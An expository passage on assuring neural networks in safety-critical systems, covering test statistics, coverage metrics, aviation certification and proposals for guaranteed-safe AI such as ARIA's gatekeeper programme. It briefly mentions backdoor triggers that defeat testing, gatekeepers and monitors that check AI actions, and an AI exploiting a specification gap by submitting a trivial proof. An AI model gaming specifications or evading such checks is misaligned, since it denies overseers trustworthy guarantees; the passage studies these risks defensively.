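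Manufacturers reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for hardware by duplicating parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Duplicating a network does not give this protection, because both copies fail on the same inputs. Even separately trained networks may share weak points, as Mao and colleagues found for certified image classifiers.

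Ordinary software has the same problem. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, avoids it by not setting a failure rate. Instead, it prescribes how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test a program, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of the tests with formal proofs.

The collision-avoidance networks could complete a long test without a collision and still be defective. By the rule of three, 1.5 million simulated encounters without a collision support a collision rate below two in a million. In Bak and Tran's simulations with aircraft at different heights, about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision, so the rate was below that bound even though the networks had a defect.

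### Fog, repeated frames and attackers

The rule assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose a landing system fails whenever there is fog, and 0.05% of test landings are in fog. The failure rate is then 0.05%, and a run of 3,000 tests has a 22% chance of including no fog and therefore no failures. The conclusion that the rate is below 0.1% is correct for the test conditions. If an airline then moves the aircraft to an airport with fog on 5% of landings, the failure rate rises to 5%, fifty times the bound.

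A weaker guarantee still holds under some kinds of change. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing, and so below r · 3/n. In the example, fog becomes 100 times as likely, so the bound is 10%. An attacker can choose an input that the tests would almost never have drawn, so no finite r applies to attacks.

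The tests must also be independent. Three thousand video frames from one approach to one runway are closer to a single test than to 3,000, because the light, weather and runway markings hardly change between frames. A team also must not reuse its tests after a repair. If it retrains the network after every failure and repeats the same 3,000 tests, the network will probably pass them all eventually, whatever its failure rate on new inputs. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure, which is easy for a collision but hard for a slightly wrong estimate.

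Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also conclude that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Random testing is still a strong method for a modest target, such as one failure in 1,000 uses. It needs no access to the weights, works for a network of any size, and covers every kind of failure the testers can recognise.

### Attacks and coverage

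Random tests rarely hit the worst inputs, so engineers also run attacks that search for them. A failed attack is weak evidence that a network has no counterexamples, as the history of defences against adversarial examples shows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the counterexamples. They broke six of those seven completely and one partly, using attacks adapted to each defence.

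Another approach is to measure how much of the network the tests have exercised. For the most critical airborne software, tests must execute every line of code and show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. Meeting this requirement tests very little of a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. The program that runs it consists of a few loops that multiply and add, so a handful of inputs executes every line.

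*DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, proposed a replacement called *neuron coverage*, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Later proposals count combinations of neurons, or divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many sections the tests reach.

The small network used earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], violates the specification y ≤ 1.9 because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. Tests can miss this violation even with full coverage. The input (0.5, 0) makes both neurons active and gives y = 1, so a single passed test achieves full neuron coverage. Adding (−0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) covers all four combinations of active and inactive neurons, and these tests also pass, with outputs 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that splits on phases also checks these four combinations,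 but it bounds the output throughout each one instead of testing one point.

Most of the evidence suggests that test sets with higher coverage do not tend to find more errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs in it that the network misclassified. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to raise coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. Coverage under some finer criteria rises when testers add adversarial examples, but this shows only that such inputs produce unusual activations. High coverage shows that the tests were varied in one technical sense, but low coverage is more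 informative because it can point to kinds of input that nobody has tried.

### Sampling for rare failures

Rare-event sampling tries to measure probabilities that ordinary sampling cannot reach. Stefan Webb and colleagues applied one such method, *multilevel splitting*, to classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). In simplified form, it estimates how often random noise changes a classifier's answer as follows:

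1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies of an image and compute the margin of the correct class for each.
2. Keep the 100 copies with the smallest margins, and note the largest margin among them as the first level.
3. Produce 1,000 new copies by making small random changes to these 100, and reject any change that lifts the margin above the level.
4. Repeat with lower and lower levels until the margin drops below zero.

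Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about one tenth. If the margin reaches zero after nine rounds, the estimate is about 10⁻⁹. The procedure may take 100,000 runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need several billion.

The method uses the margin to guide its search for failures. Suppose somebody has trained a network to fail when a small sticker appears, and a partial sticker does not lower the margin. The margin then can't guide the search towards the sticker, and the method will probably report a failure probability far below the true one. The accuracy of a low estimate therefore depends on how failures are arranged among the inputs, whereas the 3/n rule holds for any arrangement.

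In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues extrapolate from tests of moderate size to the much larger number of prompts a language model receives in use. They compute the probability that each test prompt produces a given bad response, and study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the worst of 100 has 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the trend continues, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1%, even though nobody has yet seen a bad response. The paper's method fits the trend on a different scale, which keeps the forecasts below 100%.

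The researchers report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, across several behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry. If a forecast is reassuring, the bad response should stay rare as long as the new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and the most dangerous prompts continue the trend seen in testing. The first condition fails if someone writes prompts to defeat the model, and the second fails if a hidden trigger phrase sets off the bad response.

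### Errors outside the proof

None of these tests is as strong as a proof over all allowed inputs, but tests can find errors that a proof about the network misses. One is a wrong specification, such as property 2 of the collision-avoidance networks. If the networks had satisfied that property, the proof would not have revealed that it was faulty. Testers could still find such a fault by running the system in realistic situations and asking pilots or engineers whether the results make sense.

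Fink and colleagues explain why such mistakes are likely. A safety engineer first states a requirement in words, based on an analysis of the risks. A control engineer turns it into limits on measured quantities, and a specialist in formal methods translates those limits into logic. The three use different vocabularies and may not notice when the meaning changes between steps, so they usually have to repeat the process several times.

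Errors can also come from the sensors. A proof that covers every temperature from 0 to 100 degrees Celsius may be useless if the installed sensor reports in Fahrenheit or sticks at its last value. Testing with the real sensor can reveal such faults even if nobody anticipated them.

The rest of the system, including its users, can fail too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance system TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed the controller. TCAS had given the two crews compatible advice, so verifying its outputs would not have revealed the conflict with the controller's instruction. Exercises with crews and controllers might have revealed it, if someone had thought to include contradictory instructions.

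### Letting a proof reduce the number of tests

A proof can take over part of the work of reliability testing. If it excludes failures on a set of inputs, all failures come from the inputs outside that set, and

failure rate = P(outside) · P(failure, given outside).

Suppose engineers record a million independent inputs from normal operation and find that 1% lie outside the proved set. They check the system's answers on 3,000 of the inputs outside the set and find no failures. The failure rate on such inputs is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which puts the overall failure rate below about 10⁻⁵. Without the proof, they would have had to check about 300,000 answers to establish the same bound. Recording inputs takes little work because the engineers don't need to know the right answer for each one.

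To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ with 3,000 tests, the proof would have to cover all but one in a million of the inputs that occur. It would also have to rule out every kind of failure, whereas most of the proofs described so far rule out only one kind of mistake. A collision-avoidance network has five inputs, so proofs can cover large parts of its input space. The method is nearly useless for image classifiers, because a new photograph almost never falls inside a proved region.

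### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace ran a joint project called ForMuLA to study how proofs could support certification, and published their report in April 2023. EASA describes the example as a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

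The Collins networks in VNN-COMP do the same kind of task, using a window of successive sensor readings. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of specification for these networks.

*Robustness* limits how much the estimate may change when a few readings are wrong. Between 2 and 16 inputs vary at once, by 5% to 40%, around a window picked at random from the test data, to represent noise or brief sensor faults. A sensor that always reads 10% too high makes every one of its readings wrong, so the specification would not cover this fault in a window longer than 16 time steps.

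*Monotonicity* reflects the fact that a bearing does not repair itself. If a reading that indicates wear goes up, the estimated life should not go up. The competition checks this only for shifts from a recorded window x. The estimate f(x) is then a known number, so the verifier needs one copy of the network instead of the usual two.

*If-then* properties connect a range of readings to a range of estimates. For example, if every vibration reading in the window is above a certain level, the estimate must be below 100 hours. Such properties do not depend on a recorded window, and they resemble the requirements engineers write for ordinary software.

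These properties would exclude some absurd estimates, but a network could satisfy many of the properties and still be wrong about how long bearings last. Checking its estimates requires bearings that have been run until they failed. Suppose there are 50 such bearings and the network's estimates are acceptable for all of them. Their recordings may contain tens of thousands of windows, but windows from the same bearing are not independent, so the sample size is 50, and the rule gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 6%, on the failure rate per bearing.

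A proof can extend what the tests show to readings near the recorded ones. Suppose the estimate for one recorded window is off by 4 hours. A verifier proves that small changes to the readings move the estimate by at most 5 hours, and engineers are confident that the same changes correspond to a difference of at most 3 hours in the bearing's actual remaining life. The error is then at most 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 hours for every window that close to the recorded one. The 4 comes from a test, the 5 from a proof and the 3 from knowledge of bearings, and the bound fails if any of them is wrong.

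Collins has also applied formal methods to errors on unseen data. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method that bounds this error with a mathematical guarantee, whereas the usual bounds hold only at some level of confidence.

How much evidence the bearing network needs depends on how people use its output. A wrong estimate does little harm if mechanics still inspect every bearing on the usual schedule, but it can leave a worn bearing in service if the airline skips inspections because the network predicts a long life. EASA (2026) applies this reasoning to AI tools in general. A tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on those outputs for safety without such a check.

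### Accepted, but not required

Several documents deal with evidence about neural networks in aviation, and some are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists people or works with them | Guidance, published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft of June 2026, comments closed 12 August |
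| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal of November 2025, replies to comments pending in September 2026 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development process for systems with machine learning | In preparation in August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for assessing robustness | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | A further part on assessing robustness | Draft |

None of these documents requires a manufacturer to prove anything about a network. EASA's concept papers are guidance, its specifications are not yet in force, and industry and ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

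In its guidance, EASA asks for evidence that a trained model is stable, robust and does what its developers intended. ForMuLA showed how formal methods can supply some of that evidence, and Collins Aerospace (2023) describes them as an "anticipated means of compliance". A means of compliance is a way to show that a product meets a requirement, and an applicant can propose a different one. The ForMuLA report recommends no particular method or tool. In its 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks how the applicant verified the model's robustness, and lists robustness testing among the evidence without mentioning formal proof.

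EASA proposed the specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems it wants to adapt to aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, the specifications cover systems that learn from data, with or without labelled examples, and EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning and generative AI later. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its replies by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

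The engineering organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324 together. They define its central concept, the *machine learning constituent*, as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them, treated as a single unit for assurance (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). A proof about the unit must therefore also cover the data processing. Either the verifier includes those steps, or somebody must show separately that the program carries them out correctly.

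ISO/IEC 24029-2, which is not specific to aviation, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of a neural network. The draft of part 3 cites it and defines stability as output that does not change under specified perturbations of the input. For a classifier, this is the local robustness that most verifiers check. Fink and colleagues report that the ISO/IEC 24029 series, the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 and the automotive document ISO/PAS 8800 all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industry, does not yet cover neural networks.

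Authorities have reasons to accept proofs without requiring them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that older standards assume developers start from written requirements, whereas a network's behaviour comes from data. Without complete requirements, developers could easily meet an obligation to supply proofs by proving weak specifications. EASA also says that the tools need to scale better. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa review 46 papers selected from 916 and name limited real-world validation as one of the persistent gaps, so regulators have little experience to draw on when deciding which proofs to require.

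There is a reasonable case for requiring proofs for small networks with few inputs. For the collision-avoidance networks, a verifier can now check properties in minutes that no amount of random testing could establish, so a manufacturer that didn't run it would be omitting evidence that is easy to obtain. Regulators could require proofs where suitable tools and a clear specification exist, and accept tests elsewhere. They would then have to decide which networks qualify, and revise the list as verifiers improve.

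EASA's research project MLEAP went on to try the agency's methods on three harder cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones with ACAS Xu, and visual inspection during maintenance. Only ACAS Xu has few enough inputs for the exact proofs described earlier. For the other two, even writing the specification is difficult. NASA (2024) includes formal methods among the kinds of evidence that could support a learned component in an aircraft, but leaves open how much of each kind would be enough.

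## Proposals for AI systems with guaranteed safety

Aviation authorities accept proofs as one kind of evidence among several, but some researchers want proofs to play a larger part for the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the developers of such systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, much as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They consider testing alone insufficient. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

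### A guarantee relative to a model

The term *guaranteed safe AI* refers to systems with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the system meets the specification, or violates it with at most a stated probability. These specifications usually concern the effects of a system's outputs, as in the closed-loop proofs for small controllers, whereas most specifications in the earlier cases concerned the outputs themselves.

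Suppose an AI system heats a chemical tank that must never get hotter than 50 degrees. Every minute it proposes a heating step that would add u degrees. According to the world model, the surroundings also change the temperature by anything from −1 to +1 degree per minute. A small program checks each proposal:

1. If the tank is at temperature T and T + u + 1 ≤ 50, the program carries out the proposal.
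2. Otherwise it runs a cooler for that minute, which takes away 2 degrees.

At 45 degrees, a proposal of u = 3 leads to a temperature between 47 and 49, so the program accepts it. A proposal of u = 4.5 could lead to 50.5, so the program cools the tank instead. If the tank starts a minute at 50 degrees or less, it ends that minute at 50 or less after heating and at 49 or less after cooling. By induction, it never exceeds 50.

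This proof never refers to the network that proposed the heating, so the guarantee would hold even if the network had a trillion parameters or was trying to overheat the tank. That is the main attraction of the approach, since verifiers can still prove very little about large transformers. Dalrymple and colleagues give, as one example, a language model that translates programs from C to Rust. The verifier would prove that each new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain classes of security flaw, without having to prove anything about the language model.

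However, the verifier must be able to evaluate the output. A paragraph of advice is harder to evaluate than a heating step, which is a number, or a program, which has a precise meaning, because the effect of advice depends on who reads it and what they do next.

### Levels for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels from each ranking.

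| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
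| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 5: automated tests guided by the network's internal states | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

At level 5, the highest level for world models, no world model is used because the specification holds in every possible world. For verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues think that a strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where a search of the possible cases has a known limit on how much it leaves uncovered. Level 9 requires an exact proof, and level 10 requires one that people can read and understand. They consider level 9 sufficient for exact proofs, since a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no human could follow.

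A high level for one part cannot make up for a low level for another. In the aircraft-taxiing system, a generative model replaced the camera, which makes it a level 1 world model. A level 9 proof about that system still depends on whether the generated pictures resemble real ones. BEAVER's bounds on toxic responses have a similar weakness, because the specification relies on a neural classifier to recognise toxicity.

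### Is proof the only path?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only way to be certain of controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The plan covers hardware as well as software. Graphics processors would run only programs that come with a safety proof, and drones and DNA-synthesis machines would also need a proof to operate. An attacker who wanted to spread an engineered virus would then have to get past a proof requirement at every stage.

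They expect that most of the powerful programs in such a world would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would convert what the networks learned into ordinary code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a program extracted Python code from a network that adds numbers, and the researchers proved the code correct in Dafny. This avoids the unexplained errors that spoiled many of the short proofs about small transformers, because the proof is about the code and the network is no longer needed. But extracting code that does what a language model does would be a far larger task than extracting code for addition.

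In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument for "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states. If no proof exists that it is safe, they reason, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

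The theorem doesn't limit how long a proof can be. Suppose a program reads a 256-bit number and should never open a certain valve. If it never does, a proof exists, but the shortest one might have to go through all 2²⁵⁶ inputs (about 10⁷⁷). If exactly one input opens the valve, an attacker might have to search just as long. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that anyone can exploit the system. People already rely on everyday encryption, although nobody has proved that its keys are hard to find. The theorem also applies only to systems described by axioms, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone can describe the physical world well enough.

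### What a model of the world leaves out

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing to show what proofs usually cover. Engineers verified that the landing software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the descent itself or the effects of a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

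Living things are much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, one of the most advanced whole-cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. A simulation also needs measurements to start from, and Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

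Harm is also difficult to define. A rule against misinformation has to cover more than false statements, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that a measurable substitute that works well in normal situations may fail once a capable system optimises for it.

Dickson adds that a proof that a drone cannot hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, some should already exist. Their absence is good evidence that they have been too expensive or too difficult so far. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the work, unless the difficulty lies in modelling rather than proving.

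### Wide margins and a fallback

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, replies to Dickson and other critics mainly by arguing that a model can be true without being exact. The tank's model states only that the weather and the heat lost through the pipes together change the temperature by at most one degree per minute, without predicting either one. The same method handles measurement error. If the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, the program checks T + 0.5 + u + 1 ≤ 50 instead. Dickson's demand for nearly complete data about the starting conditions is therefore too strong. Martinez Suñe also objects to Dickson's description of the goal as a failure rate of 0%, since a specification may allow a small probability of harm.

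Margins can be too wide to be useful. A model in which the surroundings might add 60 degrees in a minute is almost certainly true, but it would rule out every heating step, and under it even cooling wouldn't keep the tank safe. A critic who commented on the reply dismisses the idea that anyone can find margins that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. The reply mentions a table-tennis robot whose designers trained it entirely in simulation, representing the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs. The robot still won matches against people. This shows that a crude model can be useful, but a guarantee would require a proven limit on the model's error, and nobody had proved one.

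The difficulty is greatest where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a set of possible behaviours for each person. For a pedestrian, this could mean every path they could take without exceeding a certain speed. Another commenter asks what the equivalent would be for human psychology. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading a message, the verifier can't approve any message. If the model allows fewer behaviours, someone has to justify the limits.

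The proponents also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system that takes over when they disagree. Suppose the tank's program accepts u = 3 at 45 degrees and the thermometer then shows 49.6, outside the predicted range of 47 to 49. The surroundings must have added 1.6 degrees, so the model is wrong. The monitor switches permanently to cooling, which prevents any further rise as long as the surroundings add no more than 2 degrees per minute. Monitoring is useful even to people who believe in the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. The critic who dismissed narrow margins supports monitoring but calls it pointless for those people. However, if a burst steam pipe heats the tank from 45 to 53 degrees within one minute, the monitor detects the error too late.

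Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per minute, the tank stays safe for a day with a probability of at least 99.86%, but for a year the bound falls to 59%. This is one reason to prove safety for short periods and renew the proof, although the risk still builds up over a year unless someone also corrects the model. The value of ε also needs evidence, so the limits of testing also limit what anyone can claim about the world model. By the rule of three, supporting one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 3 million minutes, or almost six years, of observation without a mismatch.

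Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can dispute them. This is a real advantage, but testing also has an advantage over a world model, because a test on the actual tank includes the steam pipe even if nobody thought of it.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA with any sequence, and someone could use this service to build a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two kinds of protection, one much harder than the other.

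The narrower one is a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The specification is that no product matches an entry on a list, under an exact definition of "matches". Checking this requires comparing strings of letters, with no model of the human body. Ordinary software verification can handle the screening program, and the remaining work is to ensure that the machine runs that program and produces what it is told to. The guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, and AI tools that can design new ones would make this gap more serious.

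The broader proposal is to reject every sequence that could help produce a pathogen, toxin or other harmful substance, and to accept those useful for health. For each order, an AI system would verify that the risk stays below a conservative limit, which requires a model that connects molecular structure with disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likens such proposals to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argues that only a full simulation of the virus and the body could predict the effects precisely.

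A conservative rule that approved only sequences very similar to ones laboratories have used safely for decades would not need such a simulation. But it would block much of the new research for which people order DNA, and the claim that the approved sequences are safe would rest on experience instead of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. The proposal is therefore workable for listed pathogens, but the critics have the better argument about unknown ones.

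In both versions, the physical machine may not match the one described in the proof, because someone may have altered its circuits or the factory may have made a mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sealed hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Dickson expects that buyers and inspectors would still have to examine machines continually, which would require access to designs that companies prefer to keep secret.

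### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems against a world model, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

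The plan has changed twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills without specialised training. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

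ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, explains that the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which events had proved wrong. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

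One likely demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on board a helicopter with a crew. A 2026 call for proposals sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

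Earlier projects in physical domains are continuing until their planned end dates. Of these, ARIA highlights SAILS, which deals with the supply of medicines. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising applications, which it is now working with companies to build and test. This is useful preparation, but it does not yet show that an AI system can run a supply chain under a guarantee.

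ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change is not an admission that physical world models are infeasible. Still, Dickson's objections are weakest for cybersecurity, because the verifier has the program's exact text and "nobody gets in without a valid key" is much easier to define than harm.

A power grid falls between software and biology in difficulty. Engineers know the equations, measure the state of the network constantly and can write down limits on voltage and frequency. The model can also let demand vary within a range. But Ammann warns that it may be impossible to find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable. She suggests trained certificates, such as the Lyapunov functions described earlier, which so far work for systems with far fewer variables than a national grid.

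### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software have always required a lot of skilled labour. Verifying seL4, the operating-system core that HACMS used, took an enormous effort, and the work has tended to grow quickly with program size. AI systems can take over much of this labour without having to be trusted, because a small checker rejects every invalid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite two early results on Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. One AI system proved 56.5% of the library's theorems in 2020, and another proved 82.6% in 2022. By 2026, Murray could use general coding assistants to develop his Rocq proofs about rounding errors.

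Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little sign that it would help as much with models of the physical world. Progress since then supports the first expectation and leaves the second mostly untested. Faster proof search makes it easier to show that the tank's program follows its rule, but it provides no information about the steam pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI can also help with models and specifications, for example by finding situations in which two candidate specifications conflict. People would still have to decide which one they meant, and no proof checker can confirm that a model matches the world.

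Ammann similarly concludes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people examine those specifications and assumptions. One open problem she lists is how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system actually in use.

Mistakes in a specification also become more dangerous when the AI system writing the proof is capable. According to ARIA, a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the system can still exploit a gap in the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this for every input, and an AI system that looks for the easiest proof may well submit it. The checker will accept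 the proof, so someone has to notice that the specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.
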